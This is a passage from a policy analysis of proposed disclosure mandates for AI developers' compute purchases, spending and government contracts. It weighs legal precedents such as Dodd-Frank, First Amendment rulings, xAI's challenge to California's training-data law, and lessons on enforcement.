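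Neither test would exempt a leading developer. Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, so it would have passed $100 million in about three days.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a general argument for applying rules to companies based on their yearly spending on AI research or compute. This approach suits contracts and purchases, which belong to a company rather than to one model. But if a developer is privately held, the regulator would need to see its accounts to determine whether the disclosure rule applies to it. Lawmakers could address this by requiring cloud suppliers to name their largest customers to the regulator.

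Government contracts need a test that doesn't depend on whether a company trains large models, because a defence contractor that builds targeting software on someone else's model may do riskier work than the model's developer. Congress could instead require the agencies that sign the contracts to disclose them, as it did for USAspending.gov.

### One compute purchase under three designs

Yearly totals are cheap to prepare and give suppliers little they can use in negotiations, but they leave out the contract terms. A list of individual contracts shows how far a developer depends on each supplier, and the full text of those contracts lets readers check the developer's summary. Delaying publication protects the developer in negotiations but makes the information less useful for correcting faults.

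Suppose a developer signs a contract in March 2027 for 400,000 chips, each equal to an Nvidia H100, from January 2028 to the end of 2031. It pays $12,000 per chip per year, which comes to $4.8 billion a year and $19.2 billion in all. It may cancel after two years, so it must pay at least $9.6 billion. A mandate could treat this purchase in three ways:

1. **Yearly total.** The developer publishes its total compute commitments once a year, with the amount due in each year.
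2. **Delayed list.** One year after signing, it publishes the supplier's name, the total, the minimum payment, the dates and the exit rights.
3. **Full text.** Within 90 days, it publishes the contract and redacts only the addresses and security details of the data centres.

| Reader | Yearly total | Delayed list | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Commitments have grown | Who the supplier is, and that at least $9.6 billion is due whatever happens | The same, about nine months earlier, with every other term |
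| Another supplier | Demand is rising | When the contract ends; a rough guess at the price | The exact price: $12,000 per chip per year |
| A rival developer | Some capacity will arrive in later years | The size of a deal that has already started | The number of chips and their delivery date, six months ahead |

The purchase would add about 2 percent to the yearly total for a developer with commitments as large as Anthropic's $895 billion, so readers would hardly notice it.

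Under the delayed list, another supplier would have to estimate the number of chips from something like the site's power supply. If that estimate could be off by 25 percent either way, the supplier could only place the price between $9,600 and $16,000, a range too wide to help it match a 10 percent discount.

A rival could learn much more from the full text. At full speed the chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At a third of that speed, the developer could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times SB 53's threshold, in about three months. The rival could therefore predict a major new model in the spring of 2028 and rush to release its own first.

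Publishing the full text of compute contracts instead of a delayed list of purchases would help suppliers and rivals a great deal but the public very little, since nobody can judge a developer's safety from its price per chip. The public would gain more from the full text of a Pentagon agreement, because it contains the limits on use, and would learn almost nothing from the amount. A single rule for both would probably publish too much about compute purchases or too little about Pentagon agreements.

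### What audits can add

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the mine-safety rule, also made listed companies report whether their products contained "conflict minerals", such as tin and gold, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. It also required listed oil, gas and mining companies to report what they paid to governments. *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors* (Burton, 2016) collects the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) estimates of the costs, which differ greatly.

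| Duty | Estimated cost to companies | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict minerals | $3 billion to $4 billion at first, then $207 million to $609 million a year | An appeals court struck down one required statement |
| Payments to governments | $173 million to $385 million a year | A court threw out the first version and Congress cancelled the second |
| Mine safety | About $1.7 million a year | In force since 2010 |

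The conflict-minerals rule was expensive because companies had to trace materials through long chains of suppliers and pay for an independent audit of their reports on any minerals from the region. Even so, the Government Accountability Office found that most companies could not tell where their minerals came from. Mine owners, by contrast, only had to copy out citations they had already received.

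A mandate to disclose compute allocation would need a much more expensive audit than one covering only compute purchases, because allocation is more like the minerals in this respect and purchases are more like the mine citations.

### The free-speech test

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to force people to speak, and courts extend this protection to companies. Lawfare describes three levels of review. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Two tests that are easier for the government to meet apply to commercial speech. Under the intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), applies when a law requires a company to state purely factual and uncontroversial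 information. The result often depends on whether judges see a disclosure as commercial speech.

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against part of the conflict-minerals rule in 2014 and again, by two votes to one, in 2015. That part required some companies to say that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority thought the requirement made a company accept moral blame for a war. It limited the lenient test to advertising and product labels, and found that the SEC had offered no evidence that the statement would reduce the fighting. The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to report on their minerals.

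A mandate that made a developer declare itself "not shown to be safe" would probably fail for the same reason. A duty to publish a dollar amount would be less vulnerable to a legal challenge, but under the D.C. ruling it still would not qualify for the most lenient test.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, has been more receptive. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report prices, sales revenue, profits and direct costs for drugs whose prices have risen sharply, and the court upheld that law under the intermediate test in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Carlos Bea dissented over a duty to disclose pricing strategy but accepted the duties to report prices and total revenue.

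In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), the drugmakers are asking the Supreme Court to review that ruling. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the Court asked for the federal government's opinion in June.

On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruling on two California climate laws let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The panel found that requiring companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risks, was probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the panel allowed the requirement on operations and energy because the figures were factual, concerned the company's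 own operations and mattered to investors.

The majority also relied on studies showing that companies that had to report their own emissions cut them by about 7 to 8 percent. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that the state had no evidence that reporting suppliers' emissions reduced them.

By this reasoning, a duty to publish compute purchases would be fairly easy to defend as commercial speech. It could also cover unlisted companies such as OpenAI, because the panel rejected the argument that California should have covered only listed ones. A duty to publish judgements about catastrophic risk is closer to the climate-risk report that the panel blocked. Requiring developers to disclose safety practices may therefore be harder to defend in court than requiring them to disclose spending, although a list of the tests a developer has run is more factual than a forecast. Lawmakers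 would also need evidence that disclosure works, and nobody has any that is specific to compute.

The climate ruling is preliminary and could be overturned. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws entirely, because he doesn't think that being useful to investors makes company-level emissions figures commercial speech, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). A lower court must also decide whether the duty that remains in force can stand without the blocked one. A careful lawmaker would put figures and risk judgements in separate sections, so that a court could block one without endangering the other.

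### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test for AI developers is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI asked the court to block California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

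In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data disclosure law while its case continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes his order, which treated the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because customers can use them to choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later but had not shown that it was likely to. He left open whether such general summaries would help consumers, and noted that consumer curiosity alone does not usually justify a disclosure law.

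xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because the company did not identify its secrets precisely enough, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. A developer fighting a duty to publish compute contracts could be more precise, since it could point to a particular price.

xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supported transparency in a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that developers control what the public can learn about their systems. At the hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to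 reveal their training data?*, notes.

Disclosing government contracts raises fewer speech problems, because Congress could order agencies to publish their own agreements without requiring companies to say anything. Classified terms and trade secrets would remain the main obstacles.

### How the oil-payment rule lost 14 years

A federal judge threw out the SEC's oil-payment rule in 2013, partly over how the payments had to be published. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Specialized Corporate Disclosure* (Lynn, 2011) describes how the Act told the SEC to put "a compilation" of the payments online where practicable. The SEC's 2012 rule required each company to publish its full report. The judge found that the SEC had wrongly believed the Act required this, and he also faulted it for refusing to exempt countries that prohibit such disclosure.

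The SEC adopted a second version in 2016. In February 2017 Congress cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn a recent rule and bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one. The third version, from December 2020, lets companies combine payments across large regions and leave out some payments that foreign laws or contracts require them to keep secret. The first reports were not due until 2024.

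Congress wrote the mine-safety duty into the Act itself. Lynn points out that it needed no SEC rule, and companies had to comply 30 days after the Act passed. An AI mandate with the required figures listed in the statute would leave opponents no agency rule to challenge, though they could still challenge the statute under the First Amendment. The statute would be harder to update than an agency rule when developers found new ways to buy compute, such as the leases that now make up Anthropic's largest contract.

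Burton objects to all these rules on principle. He argues that the SEC exists to protect investors, and that once lawmakers use its filings for other purposes, there is almost no limit to what they can demand. A separate AI disclosure law would avoid that objection.

### Trade secrets

Securities law already requires listed companies to file the contracts on which their business substantially depends, but it lets them redact some terms. Since 2019 they have been able to do so without asking the SEC first, provided that the terms are not material to investors and that the companies treat them as confidential. The SEC can ask for the full text afterwards. A company might be able to redact a price per chip, or a limit on military use in a small Pentagon agreement, even though that limit could be the agreement's most important clause for safety.

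Companies have made heavy use of the trade-secret protection in Oregon's drug-price disclosure law, which keeps trade secrets off the public website unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, and their trade association counted more than 10,500 claims by December 2023. As of the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling, the state had never published anything a company had claimed as a trade secret.

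Removing developers' right to redact would create another legal risk, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. The Institute for Law & AI describes SB 53's redaction right as a "safety valve" against such claims. The Ninth Circuit unanimously rejected the drugmakers' claim. Judge Bea reasoned that Oregon had long allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest, so companies could not reasonably expect complete secrecy. Developers that signed confidential contracts before a mandate existed might have a stronger claim, so a rule that covered only new contracts would be legally safer. To prevent blanket redaction, lawmakers could make each redaction expire after a few years and have a regulator check a random sample.

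### Federal attempts to override state laws

California and New York acted before Congress, but a federal law could override their laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters tried again to pass it in that year's defence bill but failed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so overriding one would take a court, an agency with the necessary powers or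 Congress.

By 2026 developers were offering Congress safety rules in exchange for an override of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a leading developer's June proposal for "reverse federalism", which would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and bar states from going further. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, after criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said the override wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

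Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish contracts or spending. If Congress copied those laws and blocked state laws on the same subject, only Congress could add such a duty later. If it overrode only state laws on safety testing, states might still be free to require financial figures. Trump's order told his advisers not to propose overriding state procurement rules, so states could probably also keep publishing their own purchases of AI, but no state could make the Pentagon publish its contracts.

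### What happens when nobody collects the fines

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completing the main measurements. The government can fine sponsors that don't comply up to $10,000 a day, an amount that rises with inflation, and can withhold research grants.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Only 41 percent had reported on time, and 64 percent had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone, although it could see from the website which results were missing. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021,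 more than 13 years after the reporting law passed.

Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-government sponsors, with about three times the odds, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for an AI mandate, which would cover a few large companies with many lawyers. German companies also began publishing their accounts once the government enforced the rule requiring it.

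The size of the fine would still matter. At $10,000 a day, ignoring the law for a year would cost a developer $3.65 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute every two hours in the first half of 2026. A fine tied to revenue, like the EU's, would be harder to treat as a business expense. Americans for Responsible Innovation also suggested making safety reviews a condition of federal contracts, so that developers that failed would lose that work (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). Lawmakers could make disclosure a condition too, but that would do little to influence a developer that sells little to the government.

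A missing report is easy to spot, so a moderate fine would deter omissions if regulators always collected it. False figures are much harder to detect, so deterring them takes audits and heavier penalties. *Disclosure Reform* (Karmel, 2016) describes a proposal that would weaken this deterrent by letting companies "furnish" some information to the SEC without filing it, which would relieve them of liability for defective disclosures. That liability may be the strongest reason for developers to report their compute allocation honestly.
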